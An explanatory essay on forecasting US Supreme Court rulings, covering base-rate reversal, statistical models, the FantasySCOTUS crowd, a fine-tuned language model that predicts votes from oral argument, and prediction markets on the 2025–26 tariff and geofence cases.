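Nearly all the Court's cases are appeals. The petitioner, who lost in a lower court, asks the nine justices to overturn that court's decision. Each justice votes to reverse or affirm the decision, and the majority wins. Forecasters try to predict the individual votes, the outcome of the case, or both. They usually don't try to predict the Court's reasoning, although lower courts must follow it in later cases.

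### Why the Court mostly reverses

The justices choose which appeals to hear. According to City Journal (2026), they accept fewer than 1% of petitions, and they reverse or vacate (cancel) the lower court's decision about 70% of the time. Justices who agree with a lower court's decision have little reason to take the case, since affirming it would change nothing for the parties. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, mentions a similar theory for why petitioners have historically won at least 66% of the time.

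The base-rate rule for the modern Court is therefore to predict reversal every time. Truscott and Feldman (2025), in *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, count 44 reversals and 15 affirmances, so the rule would have been right in 75% of cases. Stiglitz uses a slightly different list of 56 cases from the same term, in which the Court reversed 41 times (73%). The rule would have been right on only 65% of individual votes, because many reversals had dissenters.

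Affirmances used to be more common. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) count 16,718 affirmances and 11,291 reversals between 1816 and 2015, so always predicting reversal would have been wrong 60% of the time. Until 1925 the law required the justices to hear most appeals that reached them, including many in which the lower court was plainly right.

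### From six facts to a random forest

Stiglitz describes a contest that Theodore Ruger and three colleagues ran between a simple algorithm and legal experts for the term that began in 2002. The algorithm used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of opponent, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed a violation of the Constitution. It sorted cases with classification trees, which work like flow charts in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 practising lawyers, who forecast only cases in their own fields. They made their forecasts before the oral argument, at which lawyers for both sides answer the justices' questions.

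The algorithm correctly predicted the outcome of 75% of the cases and the experts 59%, but they were almost equally accurate on individual votes, at 67% and 68%. As Feldman explains, a forecaster can get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the outcome if the errors include pivotal members of the majority. One wrong vote can flip the predicted outcome of a 5–4 case, whereas a forecaster can get four votes wrong in a unanimous case and still name the winner.

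The experts' 59% is the accuracy of their individual predictions. When Ruger's team took the majority prediction of the experts on each case, accuracy rose to 66%. If the Court reversed at its usual rate of about 70% that term, always predicting reversal would have been more accurate than the expert majority and fairly close to the algorithm, without requiring any knowledge of the cases.

Ruger's algorithm also depended on the habits of the nine justices who served together from 1994 to 2005. Katz and colleagues point out that it could not cover the Court before or after that period.

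Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo scored higher with a method that predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and from all nine justices' votes in earlier cases. They ignored what the case was about. *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on using language models to help resolve disputes, reports that this method was right 83% of the time. Nobody has the other eight votes before the Court rules, so the method can't really forecast rulings, and its accuracy is useful mainly as a measure of how strongly the justices' votes are correlated.

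Katz and colleagues wanted a method that worked for any group of justices and used only information available before the decision. They chose a random forest, which builds many classification trees, each from a random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. The trees differ, so some of their mistakes cancel out. The inputs included the parties, the legal issue and each justice's past rate of voting to reverse. To predict each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained the forest only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 71.9% of about 240,000 votes and 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes.

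Always predicting affirmance would have been right in 60% of those cases, but that baseline is easy to beat because the Court's habits changed so much over two centuries. For the last hundred years, the researchers used a tougher baseline, which they tuned on the same cases they tested it on. Their random forest beat it by nearly five percentage points.

One of the forest's inputs was the time since oral argument. The Court's fastest decisions are nearly always unanimous, so a long wait suggests disagreement. A forecaster who updates every week can legitimately use this information, but it isn't available on the day of the argument. When Stiglitz reran the method on the 2024 term, it got 75% of cases right. Without the information that arrives after argument, it got 73%, the same as always predicting reversal.

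### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

The law professor Josh Blackman, who helped develop the random forest, had already started FantasySCOTUS, a competition for human forecasters, in 2009. Anyone can enter for free, predict how each justice will vote, and change the prediction until the Court releases its decision. In his *Justice Alito* post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Blackman recalls that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. An algorithm he and colleagues developed reached about 70%.

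The crowd's combined forecast was right in 49 of 59 cases (83%) in the 2023 term and 42 of 55 (76%) in the 2024 term, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The seven-point drop shows how much a score based on so few cases can change in a year.

The 2024 winner, a master's student in political science with no legal training, scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points. At ten points per vote, that is 484 correct votes out of 495, or 98%. The crowd got 81%. Luck can hardly explain a gap this large, even for the best of many players. Players can revise their predictions until the last moment, so the score doesn't show how early the votes could be predicted. If the winner made all of those predictions well before the rulings, the noise ceiling for the justices' votes must be very high.

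### A language model trained on the sitting justices

Language models made it possible to forecast from the text of a case instead of a few coded facts. *Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023), an early attempt, trained nine copies of the small model GPT-2, each on one justice's written opinions, and had them vote. They got 60% of 96 cases right, compared with 54% for a single model trained on the Court's majority opinions. The nine models also produced made-up precedents to support their votes.

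Stiglitz used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on the votes themselves. The data cover about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes, starting with the 2010 term, when Justice Elena Kagan joined the Court. For each case, other language models extracted the main features of the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript. These features include what is at stake in choosing one legal rule over another and how often each justice questioned each side. The trained model, which Stiglitz calls the Experience Model, predicts whether a given justice will vote to reverse.

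Stiglitz trained the model on the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. Many researchers instead test on cases chosen at random from their whole dataset. This can overstate how well a model forecasts the Court, because cases from the same term share influences, such as the public mood or the relations between the justices. A model trained on half of a term's cases has learned some of what was unusual about that term, which a real forecaster would not know when the term opens in October. An earlier team led by Aaron Kaufman reported 74% accuracy on cases using random selection, so that figure may be slightly too high.

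Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the test term began, so it can't have been trained on the rulings. But if any of the models that extracted the features had access to news of the decisions, the summaries could contain hints of the outcome.

The Experience Model predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases correctly. The following scores, all from Stiglitz, are for the 2024 term.

| Forecaster | Votes right | Cases right |
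|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger's six facts, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest, with information from after argument | 68% | 75% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Experience Model | 74% | 82% |

The two older algorithms were hardly more accurate than the base-rate rule at predicting case outcomes. The Experience Model needed the oral arguments to beat that rule, since its accuracy on cases fell to 71% when Stiglitz retrained it without them. The crowd was best at predicting votes but not case outcomes, so its errors must have fallen more often on the votes that decided a case.

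### From nine votes to one ruling

The Experience Model gives a separate probability for each justice, and a forecaster has to combine the nine numbers into a probability for the case. The easiest method is to count the justices who are more likely than not to vote for reversal, but this ignores how likely each vote is. Suppose three justices each have a 90% chance of voting to reverse, three have a 60% chance and three have a 20% chance. The count gives a 6–3 reversal but doesn't show that three of the six votes are close to even.

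Stiglitz instead simulates each case 10,000 times. Each trial draws a random vote for each justice, using that justice's probability of voting to reverse, and ends in reversal if at least five votes are for it. The forecast is the share of trials that end in reversal. If the nine draws are independent, the forecast for the example is 69%.

But justices hear the same arguments, and a surprise that moves one of them may well move others. To allow for this, Stiglitz uses a one-factor Gaussian copula, a standard way of making random draws move together. Each justice i gets a random number

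z(i) = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · e(i),

in which m is the same for all nine justices, e(i) belongs to that justice alone, and both come from a standard bell curve. The justice votes to reverse if z(i) falls below a cut-off, which the forecaster sets so that this happens with exactly the probability the model gave. The number ρ runs from 0, for independent votes, to 1, for votes that depend entirely on the shared draw. Stiglitz chose its value using data from outside the test term.

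In the example, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance of reversal from 69% to about 62%, and at ρ = 1 it is 60%, even though each justice's probability stays the same. When votes are independent, unexpected votes by the undecided justices partly cancel out, so the side that is ahead is fairly likely to win. When votes are correlated, all three undecided justices are more likely to vote against that side together. A forecaster who ignores this correlation will usually be too confident about the case, even if every vote probability is well calibrated.

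### A lead of five cases

The Experience Model got 46 of the 56 cases right, while always predicting reversal would have got 41. The two forecasts differ only in the nine cases where the model predicted an affirmance. It was right in seven of those and wrong in two, which accounts for its lead of five. Coin flips would get at least seven of nine right about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but isn't strong evidence that the model beats always predicting reversal.

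The lead over the crowd is even smaller. Stiglitz breaks down both sets of forecasts by the final vote in 54 of the cases, and the percentages correspond to these counts.

| Final vote | Cases | Model right | Crowd right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| 8–1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7–2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 6–3 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 6–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 44 | 42 |

A two-case difference in a single term can't show whether the model or the crowd forecasts better. The comparison is also uneven, because the model's forecasts were final at the end of oral argument, while players could read months of commentary and notice how long the Court was taking. Matching the crowd with less information is arguably more impressive than beating it by two cases.

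The model's probabilities provide somewhat better evidence of skill. Its Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of being for reversal would have scored 0.23, and one who gave every case a 73% chance would have scored 0.20, so the model cut the score by about a quarter for votes and a fifth for cases. Stiglitz compares the model's score for votes with 0.35, the score of a forecaster who declares every vote certain to be for reversal. That baseline is easier to beat because the Brier score penalizes false certainty.

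Its vote probabilities were also well calibrated. Stiglitz sorted them into ten bands, such as 60% to 70%, and compared each band with how often the justices in it voted to reverse. The average gap was about six percentage points. The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should miss some of these cases, so the perfect record suggests either good luck or slightly too little confidence, though Stiglitz treats it as a sign of self-knowledge.

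### Errors that come together

Unanimous cases ought to be easy to call, since a forecaster can misjudge four of the nine votes and still name the winner. The model got 75% of the individual votes in these cases right. If its nine errors were independent, the chance of getting at least five votes right would be

Σ C(9, k) × 0.75ᵏ × 0.25⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k justices out of nine. The sum is 95%. The model's actual accuracy on the 23 unanimous cases was 87%, or 20 right.

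The shortfall suggests that the model tends to misjudge several justices at once, but 23 cases are too few to prove it. If its errors were independent, three or more misses would still happen about 10% of the time. The number of misses is also uncertain, because Stiglitz elsewhere lists five unanimous rulings that the model got wrong. That list, if correct, would be strong evidence of shared errors, because independent errors would produce five or more misses less than 1% of the time.

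All five rulings on the list were affirmances, and the model got only one of the term's six unanimous affirmances right. Stiglitz suggests, plausibly, that when a case offers few clues, the model predicts reversal because the Court usually reverses. This skews its predictions for all nine justices in the same direction, so adding up the votes does little to correct the error.

Some close votes were easier to forecast than more lopsided ones. Among the more common vote splits, the model did best on 6–3 cases, many of which divided the justices along familiar ideological lines, and worst on 7–2 cases. It was also right in 90% of cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May. The winner of FantasySCOTUS told The Volokh Conspiracy that technical disputes over a statute's wording are generally harder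 to predict than prominent constitutional cases, in which many justices have already made up their minds.

Differences between justices are harder to interpret. The Experience Model correctly predicted 86% of the votes of Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, but only 67% of Samuel Alito's. Hamilton's nine small models had done best on Alito, at 65%, and barely better than chance on Sotomayor, at 51%. The two tests covered different years and used different methods, so neither shows that a justice is predictable in general.

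### Too many ideological splits

General-purpose language models can forecast cases without special training. Stiglitz cites a 2026 paper by Amit Haim and colleagues, who prompted several of these models to predict cases from the 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% right, below the crowd's 83% that year.

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. The Court heard 59 cases that term (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*). All four models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. More broadly, Stillwell and Harrington argue that the usual accuracy figures made the models look better than they were, because much of their success in predicting individual votes came from the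 justices' ordinary ideological alignment.

Suppose a model predicts that the six conservative justices will vote to reverse and the three liberals to affirm. If the Court reverses unanimously, the model has correctly predicted the outcome and six of the nine votes (67%), even though the justices did not split along ideological lines.

The legal commentator Sarah Isgur found a similar bias in a model given the briefs for the 2024 term. The model predicted that 21% of decisions would be unanimous and 42% would be 6–3, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. In fact, 42% were unanimous, and Truscott and Feldman put the share of 6–3 decisions at 15%. Only 9% of decisions were 6–3 with the three liberal justices dissenting. The models may get their picture of the Court from news coverage, which concentrates on divided rulings, though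 neither piece of research tests this.

Asking several models doesn't necessarily help if they share a bias. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) gave three older models summaries of real disputes and asked which side should win. They agreed with the courts between 46% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Any two of the models agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the courts. Similar training data may have led them to the same mistakes, or the summaries may have slanted each question toward one side.

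Many published tests cover a single case. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three commercial legal AI systems predicted the outcome of *Chatrie v. United States*, a dispute about police access to phone-location records. All three predicted a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Constitution. The ruling matched the predicted direction but none of the predicted vote counts. This was a harder test than most because, as Feldman notes, the Associated Press expected after oral argument that the Court would allow the practice.

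The Economist has run a forecasting tool called SCOTUSbot since 2025. Good Judgment Open's *The Economist: 2025-26 Supreme Court “SCOTUSbot” Forecasting Challenge* invited people to try to beat language models on the 2025 term's most important cases. While the case over birthright citizenship was pending, Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’* reported that SCOTUSbot had predicted President Trump would lose. He did, but a newspaper analysis had described his chances as extremely low even before the argument, so predicting this outcome required little skill.

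These results probably understate what the best current systems could do. The Experience Model started from a language model released in 2024, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard forecasting questions. In the post about Justice Alito, Blackman writes that asking an AI agent about a case is now far more accurate than the old algorithm, which needed hours of manual preparation. Blackman gives no scores, and at 60 cases a year, it would take several terms to confirm that a forecaster was better, even if the improvement were large.

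### What happens when people rely on the forecasts

Most legal disputes end before a court decides them, and forecasts of the ruling can affect which ones settle. Suppose a plaintiff is suing for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $20,000. The plaintiff sees a 70% chance of winning, so a trial is worth $50,000 to them after costs. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 20%, so they expect to lose $40,000 by going to trial. They won't settle, because the plaintiff wants at least $50,000 and the defendant will pay at most $40,000. If both come to trust a forecast of 45%, a trial is worth $25,000 to the plaintiff and would cost the defendant $65,000, so any settlement between those figures leaves both better off than a trial would.

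In 1984 the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that this process filters out lopsided disputes and leaves courts with cases that could go either way. Stiglitz finds some support for this at the Supreme Court, where the model's predicted chances of reversal average 65% and few are close to 0% or 100%. This evidence is not conclusive, because a forecaster who knows little about the cases would also avoid predictions near 0% or 100%. If Priest and Klein are right, better forecasts could lower the accuracy that researchers measure, because parties would settle the predictable cases and only the difficult ones would reach a ruling.

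Stiglitz worries about the cases that courts would no longer hear. A model trained on past decisions predicts outcomes from the law as it has been, but the law changes when somebody brings a case that looks likely to lose. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court ruled in 1954 that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. A forecasting model would probably have predicted the opposite, because the Court had accepted "separate but equal" facilities since 1896. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case against segregation, doubted that a majority was ready to abandon that position.

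Marshall went ahead anyway, so a discouraging forecast doesn't always stop a case. Stiglitz therefore expects forecasts to slow legal change rather than end it. Most of the lost change might be in obscure cases where a court would have made a small exception to an old rule. A small business with an unusual contract dispute probably won't accept a high risk of losing for the sake of a principle, though a civil rights organisation may.

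Settlements also leave no written reasons for others to follow. Stiglitz cites research by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that state courts were deciding fewer disputes over electronic consumer contracts and so doing less to develop the law on them. Their research was published in 2020, before forecasts were as good as they are now. It therefore shows the kind of harm Stiglitz fears, but not that forecasting causes it.

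Forecasting models are also trained on those rulings, so with fewer new ones they would gradually become less accurate. Parties would then misjudge their chances more often, and more disputes would go to court and produce new rulings. Stiglitz thinks this could stop the decline before it is total, but sees no guarantee that the system would settle at a healthy level.

Lawyers might also use a model to choose between drafts of a brief, treating its forecast as a proxy for the justices' votes. A feature that correlated with reversals in past cases may not persuade the justices, so a draft could raise the predicted chance of winning without raising the real one.

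Forecasts could also influence judges. In March 2026 Chief Justice John Roberts said that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". If judges started to follow forecasts, the forecasts would become more accurate without containing more information about the cases. A test that compared predictions with rulings would then give the model a higher score for influencing the judges. Researchers could detect this only by comparing rulings from judges who had seen the forecast with those from judges who had not.

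Justice Sotomayor told law students in April 2026 that successful forecasts showed the justices were "way too predictable" and perhaps not open enough to new ideas, the Washington Examiner reported. Many legal philosophers instead see predictability as a virtue, because people can't follow the law unless they can tell in advance what it requires. Stiglitz suggests using a model's accuracy to find areas of law that give people too little guidance. Criminal procedure may be one, since the model got only six of ten such cases right. But defendants facing prison have reason to pursue appeals they are unlikely to win, which could make their cases harder to predict even when the law is clear.

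Supporters of legal forecasting expect it to save money and prevent disputes. A reliable forecast could spare both sides the cost of a trial, let courts concentrate on difficult cases, and help people who can't afford a lawyer understand their legal position. A business that knew it would probably lose a lawsuit over some practice might stop the practice before anyone sued. There is some evidence that forecasts encourage settlement. In an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, seeing a forecast brought people's beliefs about a case closer together. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has tried to make its rulings easier to predict by naming a case's judges about two months before the argument, partly in the hope that more parties would settle.

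A court that wanted less forecasting could wait until the morning of the argument to name the judges, as some appeals courts already do. This wouldn't work for the Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally hear every case. It could make forecasting harder by leaving opinions unsigned or by withholding dissents, as the European Union's Court of Justice does. Forecasters would then have only the ruling to learn from, as they do with the Academy, but the public could no longer see how each justice voted.

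## Oral argument: reading judges' questions and the betting that follows

The justices of the US Supreme Court deliberate in private, but they question the lawyers in public. Each side normally gets half an hour, and the justices interrupt constantly. They asked an average of 112 questions per case between 1979 and 2007. Later that week they meet without the lawyers and cast their first votes, and they issue the ruling weeks or months afterward. The hearing is an unusually direct precursor of the decision because everyone who asks a question will help decide the case, unlike the Directors Guild prize, where many of the voters have no vote at the Oscars.

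### The side that faces more questions

Before he joined the Court, John Roberts counted the justices' questions in 28 cases, half from the 1980 term and half from the 2003 term. *Inquiring Minds Want to Know* (Johnson, Black and colleagues, 2009) reports that he chose the first and last case from each of the Court's argument sessions. In 24 of the 28 cases (86%), the side that faced more questions lost. Roberts joked that a lawyer should therefore get the justices to ask the opponent more questions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 96%.

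Later research on far more cases found a weaker pattern. *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2010) analysed 2,952 cases from the 1979 to 2007 terms. Petitioners won 62% of cases overall, 71% when they faced fewer questions than the other side, and 53% when they faced more. The questions were clearly informative, but the petitioner was the better bet in both groups. These figures imply that a bet against the side that faced more questions would have won about 59% of the time, slightly less often than a bet on the petitioner.

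If the true rate is 59%, a sample of 28 cases would produce a result as strong as Roberts's only about once in 400 tries. He may have counted questions differently from the later researchers, who used computer programs. Johnson and colleagues note that the transcripts label everything a justice says as a question, including Justice Stephen Breyer's apology for having laryngitis.

Epstein and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the questions from other influences, such as the area of law and whether the federal government was a party. If P is the petitioner's chance of winning, and Q(pet) and Q(resp) are the numbers of questions to the petitioner and to the other side, the respondent, their equation is

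ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − 0.019 · Q(pet) + 0.019 · Q(resp) + other terms.

Each extra question to the petitioner therefore lowers the petitioner's odds of winning by about 2%. When both sides face the average number of questions, 56, the petitioner has about a 63% chance of winning. That chance drops to 52% if the petitioner faces 25 more questions, and to 33% if the petitioner faces 125 in total.

Johnson and colleagues got similar results for 2,086 cases from 1979 to 1995. In their model, the petitioner had a 64% chance of winning when both sides were asked the same number of questions, and a 39% chance when the petitioner was asked 50 more. Petitioners probably face at least 50 more questions in only about one case in 40. The model, which also included the justices' ideology and the government's support for either side, classified 66% of the cases correctly, or 67.5% when it used the number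 of words instead of questions. Always predicting reversal would have been right in about 60% of them.

The size of the gap depends on how united the Court is. The figures below, calculated from averages in Epstein and colleagues' data, show how many more questions the losing side faced than the winning side.

| Final vote | Cases | Extra questions to the loser when the petitioner won | Extra questions to the loser when the respondent won |
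|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 574 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 6–3 | 443 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| 7–2 | 337 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| 8–1 | 224 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| 9–0 | 1,021 | 7.6 | 9.9 |

The count is almost useless in 5–4 cases, probably because each camp of justices questions the lawyer it disagrees with and the two totals cancel out. Counting each justice's questions separately avoids this problem. ABA Journal's *A Roberts Grilling Is Bad Sign* describes a study by the psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman of 25 cases that ended 5–4. In 23 of them, Roberts asked more questions of the side he voted against. He asked that side an average of 14.3 questions, compared with 3.6 for the side he supported.

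Some justices' votes are harder to predict from their own questions. Epstein and colleagues examined each justice's questions in the 2004 to 2007 terms and found no such pattern for Anthony Kennedy, who often had the deciding vote. Clarence Thomas questioned only five lawyers in 229 cases. But both men tended to vote against the side that the other justices questioned more, so those questions could still help a forecaster predict their votes.

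### Testing a weak case or arguing with colleagues

One explanation for the pattern is that judges use questions to test an argument. A judge who gets a poor answer asks a follow-up, so a weak case draws many questions. A judge may also come to the hearing with doubts about one side's briefs and question its lawyer to see whether the doubts are justified. Epstein and colleagues attribute this second explanation to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

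The other explanation is that the justices have largely made up their minds and are using their questions to the lawyers to argue with one another. At their private conference they speak in order of seniority, and some may do little more than state a vote. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* adds that a judge who has cast even a tentative vote may fear losing face by changing it. A justice who hopes to persuade a colleague therefore has good reason to start before the conference, and can do so tactfully by exposing the flaws in a lawyer's case. William Rehnquist, chief justice until 2005, wrote that the questions "may in fact be for the benefit of their colleagues".

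*The New Oral Argument* (Jacobi and Sag, 2019) provides some evidence for this view from more than 6,000 cases argued between 1960 and 2015. The justices came to speak much more at hearings but asked hardly any more questions. Most of the increase was in comments, including conclusions and replies to other justices. The justices directed more of their remarks at the side they went on to vote against. They also sometimes helped the lawyer they supported by answering a colleague's hard question themselves, which a judge who only wanted information would have no reason to do.

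Jacobi and Sag date the change to 1995 and attribute it to growing political polarization. But Breyer had joined the Court only the year before, and Epstein and colleagues found that he spoke more words per case than any other justice. This makes it hard to separate the effect of polarization from the effect of his arrival.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Rehnquist recalled that in a "significant minority" of cases he left the hearing feeling differently, though he seldom reversed his view completely. A forecaster can rely on the questions either way, but the difference matters to the lawyer. A good answer may win over a justice who is testing the case, but one who is trying to persuade a colleague may not be open to persuasion.

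### What the hearing adds to other information

A signal can predict well on its own and still add little to what forecasters already know. Stiglitz criticizes Roberts's count on these grounds, because it didn't compare the questions with a forecast based on the parties, the legal issue and the justices' records. To measure what oral argument adds, Stiglitz trained a second version of the Experience Model without any information from it.

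Without the arguments, accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on individual votes and from 82% to 71% on cases. The model got 40 cases right, one fewer than it would have by always predicting reversal. The two versions differed in how well they identified the term's 15 affirmances. The full model predicted nine affirmances and was right about seven, while the version without the arguments predicted seven and was right about three. The briefs and lower-court decisions apparently gave the model too little information to tell when the Court would affirm.

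The size of the benefit is uncertain. The comparison covers one term, and Stiglitz compared only one trained model of each kind, so another round of training might have changed a few predictions. The result also doesn't show that question counts are especially valuable, because the full model had both the counts for each side and summaries of what the justices said.

The arguments improved the model's accuracy by at least ten percentage points for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, modestly for Roberts and Elena Kagan, and little or not at all for Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett, Thomas and Samuel Alito. Stiglitz suggests that Sotomayor and Jackson reveal more on the bench, since without the arguments the model predicted their votes about as well as those of most of their colleagues. Gorsuch's views may instead be harder to infer from the basic facts of a case, since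 the model got only about 55% of his votes right without the arguments. Each justice voted in at most 56 cases, so ten points is only five or six votes, and some of these differences could be chance.

A hearing may also help forecasters predict what the Court will write. Legalytics' *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion* compared the transcripts of 57 cases from the 2025 term with the final opinions and scored the overlap in issues and reasoning from 0 to 100. The average was 88.6. It assigned the scores after the rulings, when it is easier to see which exchanges mattered. The analysis also has no baseline. The briefs discuss many of the same issues, so comparing them with the opinions might have produced a high score too.

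### Betting on the tariff case

Prediction markets show how forecasters react during a hearing. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court had to decide whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allowed the president to impose tariffs. The exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi began selling contracts on the outcome in September 2025, and traders eventually bet more than $10 million. Until the end of October, prices mostly implied a 35% to 50% chance that the government would win. They moved little on the days the two sides filed their briefs.

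On the morning of the hearing, November 5, traders gave the government about a 40% chance of winning. That figure began to fall as Solicitor General John Sauer started speaking for the government, and it reached 18% before the challengers' lawyers had begun. After the hearing it settled near 25%. The traders who sold at 18% had heard the justices question only the government's side, so the partial recovery may reflect the questions the challengers then faced.

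A fall from 40% to 25% halves the odds, from 2:3 to 1:3. In effect, traders judged that the justices were twice as likely to behave this way if the government was going to lose as if it was going to win. The prices don't show why. Sauer may have argued badly, or the justices may already have doubted the government's case.

Lawyers had already argued the case in lower courts, so traders could guess much of what the briefs would say. The briefs may therefore have influenced the justices even though prices held steady on the filing dates. Traders had to wait for the hearing to find out what the justices thought of the arguments.

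The price rose to the mid-30s in early 2026 as the Court delayed its decision, then fell again. On February 20 the Court ruled that the Act did not authorize the tariffs.

The market had favoured the right side, but this is very weak evidence that 25% was the right probability. If the hearing had misled traders and the government's true chance was still 40%, it would have had a 60% chance of losing, compared with 75% if the market was right. The loss was only 1.25 times as likely under the market's forecast as under the older one. Reliably telling the two apart would take roughly 70 rulings that traders had priced at 25%, which is more cases than the Court decides in a year. A single Brier score doesn't help much either, because an overconfident forecast that the government was certain to lose would have scored a perfect zero, better than the market's 0.06.

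The wording of the contract was also a problem. Adler points out in *One Question, Two Tariffs* that the case concerned two sets of tariffs, "reciprocal" and "trafficking". President Trump had imposed them through different executive orders and justified them with different facts, so the Court could have upheld one set and struck down the other. But Polymarket sold a single contract on whether the Court would rule in favour of "Trump's tariffs".

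Suppose there was a 20% chance that the Court would uphold both sets, a 15% chance that it would uphold only one and a 65% chance that it would uphold neither. The government's chance of winning was then either 20% or 35%, depending on whether a partial victory counted, so two traders who agreed on all three probabilities could still disagree about the right price.

Adler writes questions for Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong track records. The company asked about each set of tariffs separately. Its forecasters at first thought the reciprocal tariffs were more likely to be struck down, but the two forecasts converged after the hearing. By early February they gave about an 80% chance that the government would lose on the reciprocal tariffs, while Polymarket's price implied a chance in the mid-70s. Good Judgment competes with prediction markets, which gives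 Adler a reason to criticize them. But the criticism is sound, since Polymarket avoided a dispute only because the Court treated both sets of tariffs the same way.

### Misreading the hearing in *Chatrie*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began with the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. They narrowed the list of phones in stages and identified Okello Chatrie. The justices agreed to decide only whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The lower court had split evenly on whether obtaining the data was a search.

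After the hearing on April 27, AP's *Supreme Court seems inclined to allow police to use geofence warrants* (2026) and Stateline's *U.S. Supreme Court weighs how far police investigations can go* (2026) reported that the police seemed likely to win. Totenberg's *Privacy and law enforcement clash* (2026) described the Court as divided. On June 29 the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search.

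The predictions were partly right. According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment*, the justices did not declare the warrants unconstitutional. They set aside the lower court's decision and sent the case back for that court to decide whether the search had been reasonable. Chatrie won the appeal, but police could still seek geofence warrants, so a contract on whether the Court would "allow geofence warrants" would have been very hard to settle.

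The three legal AI tools that predicted a reversal worked from a transcript of the same hearing, the briefs and part of the case record. National Law Review published their predictions on June 17, twelve days before the ruling. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) lists the majority as Kagan, Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson, with Gorsuch agreeing only with the result. Each tool missed the exact vote count but got eight of the nine individual votes right. The two that predicted 5–4 wrongly had Kavanaugh siding with the police, and the third wrongly had Barrett siding with Chatrie.

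Always predicting reversal would also have predicted the outcome correctly, along with six of the nine votes. The tools were less accurate about the reasoning. They predicted that the Court would find fault with the warrant, mainly because no judge had supervised the later stages of the search, but the Court left the warrant's validity to the lower court. It's unclear whether the tools interpreted the hearing better than the reporters did or gave it less weight. Asking them before the ruling for a second prediction without the transcript would have helped settle this.

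One failure doesn't show that reporters usually misread hearings. Feldman contrasts *Chatrie* with *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case from the same term in which press reports of the hearing correctly indicated which way the Court would rule. Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for *The New York Times*, checked her reports from the 2002 term and found predictions in 16 cases. Johnson and colleagues write that she did better than both the algorithm and the legal experts who competed that year. But she made predictions only when she was very sure, while the algorithm had to forecast every case. A fair test of reporters would have them give a probability after every hearing.

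### Lawyers who avoid questions

After *The New York Times* reported on the research into question counts, some people took it to mean that lawyers should keep their heads down and finish early to avoid questions. SCOTXblog's *What Do Questions at Oral Argument Mean?* mentions this advice and objects that it confuses cause and effect, because questions reveal doubts a justice already has rather than making the justice vote against a side.

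Suppose the justices doubt a petitioner's case and would ask the petitioner's lawyer 81 questions, while the respondent's lawyer faces the usual 56. If the petitioner's lawyer avoids 25 of those questions, Epstein and colleagues' equation raises the petitioner's predicted chance of winning from 52% to 63%. The real chance has not improved, because the justices still have the same doubts, which makes this an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. It may even fall, since the lawyer has given up an opportunity to answer a justice who was open to persuasion.

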